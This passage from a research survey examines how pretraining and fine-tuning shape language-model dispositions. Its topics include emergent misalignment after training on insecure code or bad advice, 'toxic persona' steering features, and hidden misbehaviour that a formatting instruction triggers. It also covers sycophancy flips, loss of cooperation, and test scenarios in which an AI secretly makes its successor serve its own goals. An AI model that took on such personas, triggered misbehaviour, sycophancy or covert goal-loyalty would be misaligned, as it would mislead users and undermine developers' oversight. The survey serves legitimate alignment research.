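The researchers took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most and tested each by steering. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction d to the model's internal state h as it runs, so that h becomes h + αd. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α suppresses it. Ten features stood out, and the most powerful responded to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm.

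Reinforcement learning had the same broad effect, although it provided only scores, not villainous example answers to copy. When the researchers rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for bad answers, it sometimes mentioned other identities in its written reasoning, including a "bad boy persona".

A small amount of further training reversed the effect. The researchers took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it on secure code. After 35 updates, or about 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of updates. Secure code contains no lessons about how to treat a user, so 120 examples could hardly have taught good behaviour from scratch. The helpful assistant was most likely still in the model after the bad training. On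 a broader set of tests, though, some misbehaviour was still above its original level after 180 updates.

The bad character can also survive the good training. Dubiński and colleagues gave a misaligned GPT-4o 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, after which it looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions. When they also told it to format its answers as Python strings, as in the insecure programs, only 0.41% of answers were misaligned, but that was roughly ten times the rate without the instruction. The gap was far larger when they mixed the two kinds of data from the start. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the plain questions and 22.3% with the formatting instruction. A second character triggered by the formatting would explain these results, but so would a model that had merely learned to misbehave on prompts resembling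 its training data.

### Where the features come from

Wang and colleagues suggested that the characters form in pretraining, and Vetter and colleagues tried to find the texts responsible. They first confirmed that steering works in their four open models. Steering with one feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning, while randomly chosen features had almost no effect. They then ran a million web documents through the models and ranked them by how strongly each activated the harmful features. Descriptions of fictional villains ranked near the top, along with texts about domination and abuse, and some features responded to mockery on any subject.

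Fine-tuning on these documents did not produce coherent misalignment, even when the researchers reformatted them as answers to users. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, and after training on 1,000 of those pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time. The rate was 4.0% with pairs inspired by random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that such data attach an existing character to the assistant's role rather than build a new one. They leave open whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style made the difference.

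The link to pretraining is still only a correlation. The million documents came from an open collection that stands in for the models' undisclosed training data, and a text can activate a feature without having helped to create it. A direct test would remove text about villains from the pretraining data and see whether fine-tuning on bad advice still caused broad misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* tested a different intervention, adding stories of well-behaved AI, which did not prevent emergent misalignment.

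### Which harmful examples matter, and to which model

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, approached the question from the fine-tuning data. They wanted to know whether all harmful examples contribute equally to the effect and whether the same ones matter in every model. They used influence estimates, calculated with a formula called an influence function for a behaviour φ and the weight w of training example m:

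dφ/dw = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, m)

Here θ is the trained weights, φ is the model's tendency to give misaligned answers, and ℓ is its error on the example. The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which a small change to the weights increases a quantity fastest. H describes how the total training error curves around θ, and corrects for weights moving more freely in some directions than others. An example scores high if learning it would also push the model towards misaligned answers. H is too large to compute exactly, so the researchers used an approximation, and for most models they used a simpler score that only compares the directions of ∇φ and ∇ℓ.

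They checked the scores by retraining. After training on bad career advice, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 that had already been through supervised fine-tuning gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the highest-scoring fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%. Each figure comes from 12 training runs. The scores also worked better than a classifier for harmful text, so the examples that look worst are not always the ones that misalign a model most.

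Models trained only on the lowest-scoring fifth of examples also gave bad career advice less often (just under 80% of the time, against about 95%). Some of those examples may therefore score low because they teach the narrow task poorly, which would explain part of the difference.

When Paulo and colleagues filtered Olmo's training data, scores from Qwen and Llama models usually changed the misalignment rate less than Olmo's own scores did. For car advice, rankings from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6. For career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Rankings from repeated runs of a single model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so chance alone doesn't explain the disagreement between models.

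The same examples had different effects on different models, so something about the models before fine-tuning must matter. This doesn't establish that their earlier training decides what fine-tuning can bring out, because the models differed in size and design as well as in their data. If pretraining data were decisive, the examples' effects should be more similar within a model family than across families, and the researchers found no clear sign of that. Every model also became misaligned, and the models differed only in which examples contributed most. The researchers could not explain what made an example influential. Confident and plainly wrong advice tended to get higher influence scores, but choosing examples by those qualities worked less well than choosing them by score.

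*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects the persona explanation, but it gives better evidence that a model's earlier state matters. Li, Dai and colleagues measured the internal activity of six assistants before any harmful fine-tuning. They compared the activity for each of 822 test prompts with the average for the harmful examples the model would later see. The closer a prompt was to that average, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, and was close to zero in the original assistants. The way a model already represents prompts therefore predicts fairly well where the effects of bad training will spread. However, the researchers studied finished assistants, so their results can't separate the contribution of pretraining from that of post-training.

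### A change of character or a worn-out mask

Emergent misalignment changes many behaviours at once, including ones the fine-tuning data did not cover. This fits a change of character better than damage to a mask over one behaviour.

Three findings count against damage to safety training as a full explanation of the effect. A defender of masking could argue that safety training is a single broad mask over everything harmful, so any damage to it exposes everything at once. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) similarly describes the effect as an erosion of safety training. But training on secure code, which should wear down a mask about as much as training on insecure code, left the GPT models aligned. Wang and colleagues also used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and training on bad advice misaligned it about as much as it did the ordinary version.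 In reinforcement learning, similar versions of o3-mini did become more misaligned than the safety-trained one, so safety training gave some protection there. Finally, Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century, although no safety training had been suppressing such answers.

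But the change of character is often incomplete. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one Qwen model on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned one, yet when asked each test question ten times, they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions, respectively.

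Wang and colleagues found that different datasets produced different mixtures of misbehaviour. This is compatible with the theory of Marks and colleagues, who expect a range of characters rather than a single one. But a theory that allows any mixture of traits is harder to refute.

### Whether a character is a mechanism

"Character" may be only a convenient description of what a model writes. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that much research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, including work on emergent misalignment, infers too much from outputs and does too little to test causes.

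Steering experiments are the main reply from interpretability research. If changing one feature makes the model more or less villainous, and the same feature responds to villains in ordinary text, then the character corresponds to something that affects the model's behaviour. *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper from 2026, accepts this for the assistant and the "evil" persona, concluding from such studies that dedicated mechanisms support both.

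Li and colleagues show that fine-tuning may not select the same villainous character in every misaligned model. For each model, they extracted a direction in its internal activity associated with misaligned answers. In Olmo, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Rewriting the training data in a different format, with the same content, also cut misalignment by about half on average. The harmfulness of answers depended on a prompt's distance from the training data in the fine-tuned models but not in models prompted to act evil, so fine-tuning had done something other than put the model into an evil role.

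Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful training may damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models answer a questionnaire on moral values in 100 different roles, such as a tour guide in the Himalayas. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings in 19% of answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. It still perfectly followed a simple instruction to look up numbers, so it hadn't just lost the ability to answer in the required form. The original models rated care and fairness low when playing an openly toxic character, but the models trained on insecure code still rated them high.

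This counts against the idea that fine-tuning leaves the other characters as they were, though the default character could also have changed. Even fine-tuning on secure code made the four models' answers in a given role much less consistent. It lowered the researchers' measure of stability by 60% on average, compared with 75% for insecure code.

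## The case that fine-tuning changes or creates dispositions

Some researchers think post-training changes or creates dispositions, rather than only masking old ones or selecting among characters the model already had. They point out that assistants do some things their base models hardly ever do. They also find that fine-tuning changes a network's internal activity well before its last few layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it makes a thin addition to an unchanged model.

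Supervised fine-tuning could plausibly create new dispositions. It trains a model on a huge number of exchanges in which the user's wording determines what a good answer is. The model could learn from these to give the user's words more weight than the evidence warrants, even if pretraining had not taught it to.

### Biases that base models mostly lack

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, using cues that shouldn't affect an answer. They gave the base and post-trained versions of five models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The seven kinds of cue included a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong labels, and a fake earlier turn in which the model had apparently already chosen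 wrongly. They counted a flip when a model answered the plain question correctly but, with the cue added, picked the wrong answer it pointed to.

Across all the tests, the Llama 3.1 base model flipped 11 times and the assistant about 5,950 times. For Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2, the base model's count was between 1% and 4% of the assistant's. Only Qwen2.5's base model flipped more often than its assistant. This may be because Qwen's developers had used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, but the researchers couldn't test this.

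Among questions that OLMo 2 answered correctly without a cue, the flip rate was 5.3% in the base model and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Raw counts can mislead because a base model that seldom got the plain question right would have few chances to flip, but given these rates, that can't be the whole explanation.

A model might also register a cue internally without acting on it. To check, the researchers took each assistant's average internal activity on prompts where it flipped, μ_flip, and where it resisted, μ_resist, and computed the direction between them:

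d = (μ_flip − μ_resist) / ‖μ_flip − μ_resist‖

Each prompt's score is its activity along d. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen resisted one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On datasets left out of the calculation of d, the average AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the assistants. Subtracting d from the activity corrected 7% to 20% of the flips, compared with under 5% for a random direction, so these directions affect the answers as well as predict them. Gupta and colleagues report such directions for all seven biases, but they couldn't run the held-out test for one bias because it had only one dataset.

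Most base models flip too rarely for this calculation, so the researchers borrowed the assistant's results. They ran the same prompts through the base model and looked for a direction in its activity that separated the prompts on which the assistant had flipped from those on which it had resisted. Hard questions alone could produce some separation, so they repeated the test without the cues and took the difference. For the user's suggestion, the AUROC was 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it, a gap of 0.17 before rounding. For five biases that don't resemble an instruction, the gap averaged only 0.03. (These figures leave out Qwen.)

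This suggests that pretraining lets a model notice a user's suggestion, and that post-training supplies most of the tendency to follow it. But the test uses results borrowed from one assistant, so it measures only whether a base model's activity predicts which questions that assistant will get wrong. A base model that had a strong tendency to follow suggestions, but on different questions, would also show a small gap.

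### What base models do when a user disagrees

Other researchers found much more sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in base models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models through their training and found that supervised fine-tuning reduced one form of sycophancy and increased another. One benchmark pushes back repeatedly after a correct answer about mathematics or medicine. The base models scored 59–78% for switching to a wrong answer, and fine-tuning lowered this to 51–61%. Another benchmark measures how readily a model validates users and accepts their assumptions when giving personal advice. Fine-tuning raised those scores from 41–53% to 75–84%. The researchers had to discard incoherent replies from the base models, so the base-model figures describe only their more assistant-like behaviour.

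Counting changed answers also mixes up two things. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated how strongly a suggestion influences a model from how firmly the model preferred its own answer. If p(a) is the probability of the model's own answer and p(x) that of the suggested one, then

gap = log p(a) − log p(x)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

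The model switches to the suggested answer only if the suggestion's push is at least as large as the original gap between the two answers' log probabilities. Suppose a base model gives its own answer 50% and the suggested one 25%, a gap of 0.69, while the assistant gives them 80% and 10%, a gap of 2.08. A push of 1 would make the base model switch but not the assistant, even though the suggestion influenced both equally.

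In the five model families studied, post-training made models prefer their own answers much more firmly. Every base model already moved towards suggested answers, and gave a professor more weight than a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two suggestions, the one that influenced the base model more also had more influence on the assistant trained from it. Pretraining seems to have supplied this form of deference, and post-training mostly changed its strength.

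The results were different when Yao and colleagues challenged a model's answer by replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could test mostly kept their correct answers, and almost always kept the ones they had preferred most firmly. Most assistants gave up more than half of their least firm answers, and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. In the Tülu 3 models, this tendency was strongest right after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. This is better evidence for a new disposition because the comparison accounts for how firmly each model preferred its answer.

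The two teams' findings conflict on simple suggestions. Yao and colleagues found that base models followed "I think the answer is B" more often than the assistants fine-tuned from them did, while Gupta and colleagues found that base models almost never followed such suggestions. Both teams tested four of the same base models but used different prompts, which most likely explains the conflict. If so, a base model's apparent sycophancy depends heavily on the prompt.

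Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile some of these results. They examined 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, each running from a base model to a finished assistant. They wrote a first verdict for the model on a short moral story, then measured how much more likely the model was to switch its verdict after a user disagreed than after a neutral remark. Most lineages already gave way to disagreement before post-training. In Olmo 3, the effect rose from 0.24 to 0.59 during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, just as instruction data entered the training mix. In Apertus, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, then rose from 0.10 to 0.27. These two cases suggest that the tendency comes from instruction data, whichever stage contains it, but K2-Horizon showed it from its earliest available checkpoint.

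Fine-tuning seems to shape which questions a model gives way on under pressure. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint's pattern of giving way predicted the finished assistant's, beyond what its answers without pressure already predicted. A score of 0 means no help and 1 means a perfect match. Base models had a median score of 0.03. In six assistants studied more closely, the checkpoint after preference training scored 0.85 to 0.98 when the user disagreed by stating an opinion. The best score from a different assistant built on the same base model was 0.44.

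In one story, someone gives peanut cookies to a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Disagreement raised the chance of a switch from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own assistant, though both came from the same Llama base model. If fine-tuning only masked that base model, or if the assistants inherited their character from it, there would be little reason to expect such different weak points. The result also makes the small gaps found by Gupta and colleagues less surprising, since a base model can switch often without switching on the same questions as the assistant.

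Some behaviours that start in supervised fine-tuning persist through later training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes unintended behaviours that Tülu 3 models learned from their fine-tuning examples. Preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, but generally didn't eliminate them.

### Cooperation in repeated games

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, looked for changes in models' tendency to cooperate, a disposition with no correct answer. They compared the base model, the supervised checkpoint and a later preference- or reward-trained checkpoint in each of seven model lineages. Copies of the same checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds in games that set a player's own interest against the group's. The table gives the average share of cooperative choices when the models could see the last 40 rounds and the payoffs were those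 most favourable to cooperation.

| Choice that counts as cooperation | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a shared pool | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| Take less from a shared resource | 68.0% | 31.4% | 23.6% |
| Pay to benefit the other players | 54.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Volunteer to provide a shared benefit | 80.6% | 51.9% | 46.0% |
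| Join a project that needs enough members | 87.2% | 80.8% | 85.2% |

Most of the drop came with supervised fine-tuning. Post-trained models also reacted more to past rounds than base models did. Showing a model 40 past rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after later training. The difference between 8 and 11 was small enough to be due to chance.

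The base models' figures may partly reflect a failure to understand the games. In the game about paying to benefit others, they cooperated 53% to 54% of the time at every payoff, which is close to chance. A model that didn't understand the game would also be unaffected by its history, and post-training could then have taught it to follow the game, with selfishness as a side effect. But this can't explain all the results, because the base models volunteered less as volunteering became more expensive, by about as much as the supervised checkpoints did, and two of them cooperated noticeably less when shown more history.

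Later training can also raise cooperation again. Liu and colleagues followed the Nemotron-Cascade model through seven stages and found that a late stage of instruction-following reinforcement learning made it more cooperative. However, its cooperation still fell more than the base model's when it was given a longer history of past rounds. The level of cooperation and the reaction to past rounds therefore seem to be partly separate dispositions, and a test that measured only the level could miss a lasting change.

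Single decisions can also be misleading. In the shared-pool game, the later checkpoints contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the supervised ones when they made a single choice, but contributed slightly less over repeated rounds.

### The loss of varied answers

Assistants also tend to give similar answers when given the same prompt repeatedly, while base models' answers vary more. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, collected 16 answers per prompt from 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the Think version, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and the later stages changed little. In the Instruct version, supervised fine-tuning removed 38%, and preference training removed another 23 percentage points. Models trained with reinforcement learning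 directly from the base model kept 93%.

The answers used to fine-tune the Think version came from only two other models, which may explain its larger early loss of diversity. But the Instruct version started from the Think version's supervised checkpoint, which had already lost most of its diversity, and then regained a median of 40% of that loss from more varied data. The 38% is therefore not a separate measurement of what supervised fine-tuning does.

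Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models skip their written reasoning. Accuracy on hard tasks dropped, but the variety of answers hardly recovered, so the reasoning format wasn't responsible for the loss of variety. Part of the loss came from the models making fewer errors, since wrong answers differ from one another. Among correct answers alone, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, about 60% in mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions.

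Fine-tuning does make a model's answers less varied, but this is weak evidence against the idea that it selects a character. An assistant that writes as one author will give less varied answers than a base model that writes as many, even if it could still write as the others. To tell whether fine-tuning removed the other authors or left them intact, researchers would need to prompt the assistant to write as different people and see whether the variety returned.

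### How far the changes reach into the network

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that fine-tuning can change a model a lot even when the model stays very similar by broad measures. This matters for the GPT-2 experiments on toxic text, where almost identical weights before and after training seemed to support masking. Chopra trained separate copies of Google's Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and using software tools. The copies' raw internal activity kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with the original's. Chopra then broke this activity into features with sparse autoencoders trained on the original model. In the 22nd of 26 layers, the similarity between the features' activity before and after training fell to 0.56 for logical inference and 0.71 for refusing harmful requests.

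Chopra also counted features that switched on or off along the main directions of change. Safety training disrupted 30 features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. No other task disrupted more in layer 7. Tool-use training disrupted 10 in layer 7 and 50 in layer 22.

These counts are less informative than they look because Chopra kept the ten most affected features for each direction that stood out. The counts of 30 and 10 therefore represent three directions and one. By the broader measure, safety training still changed layer 22 more than layer 7. The starting model was also already an assistant, so the experiment measured the effect of extra safety training, not the effect of turning a base model into an assistant.

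The results are evidence against a literal "thin layer" of safety near the end of the network, but they don't rule out masking, because a mask can begin in early layers, as it did in GPT-2. Chopra measured how much the features changed, not how easily the old behaviour could return.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examines a method for finding features that only the chat version of a model uses, which trains a single sparse autoencoder on the base and chat models together. Most of the features that the standard version of this method labelled chat-only were doubtful, because it can wrongly treat a feature as useless to the base model. A smaller set passed stricter checks, so fine-tuning does seem to create some new features.

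The training method may matter as much as the depth of the change. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied sycophancy and the habit of getting stuck repeating text. For each checkpoint they found a small set of directions, U, that captures the internal activity accompanying the behaviour. They compared two checkpoints a and b with the overlap

S = (1/r) ‖U_aᵀU_b‖²

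where r is the number of directions, and S is 1 for identical sets and near 0 for unrelated ones. Supervised fine-tuning altered these directions substantially, while reward-based training largely preserved them. The researchers concluded that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite the structure behind a behaviour, while reward-based training mostly changes how the model uses it.

If that holds generally, it would explain part of the disagreement about masking, because the GPT-2 experiments used only DPO. But a structure that training has moved might be just as easy to move back.

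### Whether the base model really lacked the behaviour

Comparisons between released checkpoints are observational. Training stages differ in data, objective and length, and Huang and Cai acknowledge that they can't isolate which of these causes a change. Supervised fine-tuning may also show the largest effects partly because it usually comes first. Separating these causes requires controlled experiments such as cross-tuning, which exchanges instruction data between base models.

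A base model may also lack a behaviour only because it doesn't yet follow instructions or hold a conversation. For example, it may keep its answer after a user objects only because it doesn't recognise the second message as an objection. Yao and colleagues had to leave the OLMo 2 base model out of their conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter.

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) shows that a test designed for base models can reveal abilities they have before post-training. When given software problems to fix, the Qwen3.5 base model often edited the code and tested it, although it was worse than the post-trained assistant at recovering from mistakes and finishing the job.

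This objection is weaker against some of the cue-bias results. Base models are good at continuing a pattern, and they don't need to follow instructions to copy examples with wrong labels, so their resistance to those examples is harder to dismiss as a failure to understand the task. Gupta and colleagues still allow that post-training may have changed how models use context in general, without creating a separate tendency for each bias.

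Looking inside the network doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list of names paired with tasks, added distracting text, and asked which task went with one of the names. The OLMo 2 base model failed 194 of 400 trials, and the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning failed 58. The accuracy of a probe that read the right answer from the model's internal activity rose from 79% to 95%.

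The probe already worked on 79% of trials in a base model that answered only about half of them correctly, so supervised fine-tuning may not have built the model's record of the pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha say that their comparison "does not establish which stage formed the underlying representation". Fine-tuning could have built part of the record, strengthened it or only made it easier to read. Their experiment tested a capability, but the same uncertainty applies when a probe finds a disposition more clearly in an assistant than in its base model.

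A probe can also fail because the network's activity has shifted, even if the information is still there. During reinforcement learning on code, the accuracy of a probe trained on the Olmo 3 base model fell from 86% to 71%. When the researchers trained a new probe at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 79%. A direction taken from an assistant could look absent in a base model for the same reason. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by computing a new direction from each base model's own activity.

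## Which stage a disposition comes from: experiments that swap or rebuild a stage

Experiments that change one training stage and keep the others the same can show whether that stage is responsible for a behaviour, which comparisons of released checkpoints can't. If two assistants differ only in their pretraining data, a difference in behaviour larger than chance would explain must come from that data.

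Such experiments are expensive mainly when they rebuild pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* estimates that building each of its 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch took about 20,000 processor-hours, or $35,000. One run of preference training in the same study took five hours on six processors.

Post-training takes little enough compute that researchers can vary it hundreds of times. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes 297 checkpoints that differ in the order of their post-training stages and in the political mix of the data. After supervised fine-tuning with the mix set to 0, 0.5 and 1, the models' agreement scores on the questions the training covered were 0.00, 0.51 and 0.98, which the paper classes as Republican, neutral and Democratic. So post-training can set a disposition almost completely when the data address it directly. Dispositions that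 the post-training data barely cover are harder cases.

### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) judged rebuilding pretraining too expensive, so they used cross-tuning, in which they fine-tuned each of two existing base models on the other's instruction data. They studied 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement known from human psychology. One is the framing effect, as when someone prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate.

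They separate latent bias, a tendency that pretraining leaves in the network, from observed bias, which shows in the model's answers. On this view, a base model could answer without bias and still pass on a tendency that appears only after fine-tuning. They also assume that chance events in fine-tuning change the observed bias but not the latent one.

The two base models were OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, and Google's T5-11B. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5's developers had fine-tuned it on Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. The researchers picked this pair because the data were public and the two original assistants showed some biases in opposite directions. They trained each base model on each dataset three times, producing 12 models. The three runs used different random seeds, which change the order of the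 examples and the starting values of the newly trained weights.

For most biases, the score compares answers to a neutral question and to the same question with a biasing element added:

score = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ is the answer to the neutral version, a₂ is the answer to the biased version, and k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means the human-like error. Suppose a model would give 50% of a budget to a project, but gives 70% when first asked whether it intends to give more than 74%. With k = −1, its anchoring score is 20/70, or about 0.29.

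If a bias comes from the base model, the two OLMo columns below should be similar, and if it comes from the instruction data, the two Tulu-2 columns should be similar. Each number is an average over three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (judging an argument by how believable it is) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
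| Loss aversion (weighing losses above equal gains) | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief bias and the framing effect closely follow the base model. Loss aversion follows the data just as clearly, but with 32 biases, a few would probably do so by chance.

To judge the overall pattern, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and asked which grouping of the points was tighter. Their main measure was the silhouette score. For each model it takes the average distance a to the others in its group and the average distance b to those in the other group, and calculates

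s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average of s is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. When the researchers replaced the 32 averages with scores for thousands of individual scenarios, the figures were 0.066, 0.034 and 0.006, in the same order. When an algorithm divided the models into two groups without using any labels, the groups matched the base models with two exceptions.

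The base model therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but 0.104 is a low score. Models that shared a base were on average only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, and models that shared instruction data about 4% closer. The title's phrase "planted in pretraining" is strong for such a small difference.

### Whether pretraining explains the grouping

The experiment doesn't show that pretraining data caused the result, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size, architecture and training objective. T5 has separate parts for reading input and writing output, and it learned by filling in gaps in text, while OLMo learned by predicting the next token. Any of these differences could affect how a model responds to fine-tuning, and cross-tuning changes them all at once.

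The method of fine-tuning may also have favoured the base model. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original matrix of weights W and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices, so the correction can change W in only a limited number of independent directions. The researchers also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices could keep a model closer to its starting point than normal fine-tuning would.

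They checked that their versions recovered at least 85% of the original assistants' improvement on a test of general knowledge. The biases matched less well. Across the 32 biases, the averaged scores correlated with the original assistants' scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. On the framing effect, for example, the original T5 assistant scored 0.44 and the original OLMo assistant 0.35, so the large gap in the table appeared only in their versions. The loss aversion result is also doubtful, since the original OLMo assistant scored −0.02 after training on Tulu-2.

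Chance also affected some biases more than the averages suggest. Three T5 models trained on the same Flan data scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favouring their own group. Running each combination only once could easily have led to the wrong conclusion about which stage a bias came from.

Itzhak and colleagues also examined six assistants that other groups had made from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B by full fine-tuning on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. These two base models are much more alike in design than OLMo and T5. Grouping the assistants by base model again gave a higher silhouette score than grouping them by instruction data (0.096 against 0.014). This makes it less likely that LoRA or the unusual design of T5 produced the whole result. With only six models, though, there are just ten ways to divide them into two groups of three, so even the best possible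 grouping would come up by chance one time in ten.

This finding and the evidence from Gupta and colleagues that base models mostly lack such biases can both be true if pretraining affects how a model reacts to instruction data without giving it the finished habit. Itzhak and colleagues also saw little bias before fine-tuning, when OLMo scored 0.04 on belief bias and T5 scored −0.03. After their developers' fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. So fine-tuning made the bias visible, and the base model influenced its direction. The experiment doesn't establish whether that influence should be called a "latent bias", because nobody looked for one inside the network.

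### Rebuilding pretraining with different text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* changes the base model much more cleanly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether a model behaves worse as an AI assistant because it has read so much about AI behaving badly. They trained models of identical design on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and varied only the material about AI.

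The researchers pretrained one model on the unfiltered text. For a second, they used a keyword list to remove documents about AI, including stories about hostile machines. This filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data. They gave two more models the unfiltered text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AI acts well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

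The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The researchers drew 2,671 scenarios from articles and similar sources, and wrote thousands of artificial documents about situations like each of these. They drew the other 1,503 from textbooks and wrote no documents for them, to see whether the effect would spread to them.

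All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, based on the recipe for Olmo 3. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. After post-training, every model's prompt described it as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Assistant, article questions | Assistant, textbook questions |
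|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The difference between the first and last rows is large, and about two-thirds of it remained after post-training. It also appeared on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. Because all the models had the same post-training, this is the best evidence so far that pretraining content can affect a finished assistant's dispositions.

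The benefit of filtering held up less well, falling from 14 percentage points in the base models to about 6 in the assistants. Post-training also removed most of the differences between the models on a test of personality traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. How much of pretraining's influence survives therefore depends on the trait and on how the researchers changed the data.

The high scores also call for caution. The researchers asked each two-option question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The scores of 45% and 51% are close to that, but the 9% is too low to come from guessing. The unfiltered model also showed the strongest preference for one position of any model in the suite, so part of its score may reflect trouble with the format rather than a preference for misaligned actions.

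### Where persistence breaks down

The model pretrained on text about misaligned AI went from 51% before post-training to 21% after it, well below the unfiltered model's 34%. This ordering held under all four prompts the researchers tried. If post-training simply left part of each base model's disposition in place, this model should have ended up the worst.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on accounts of bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Training on thousands of accounts of AI systems deceiving people or resisting shutdown may make a model better at recognising such actions, and post-training can then turn that knowledge into a disposition to avoid them. This is still a guess, and it can't be the full explanation, because adding the same kind of documents only near the end of base-model training made the finished assistant worse than the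 unfiltered one.

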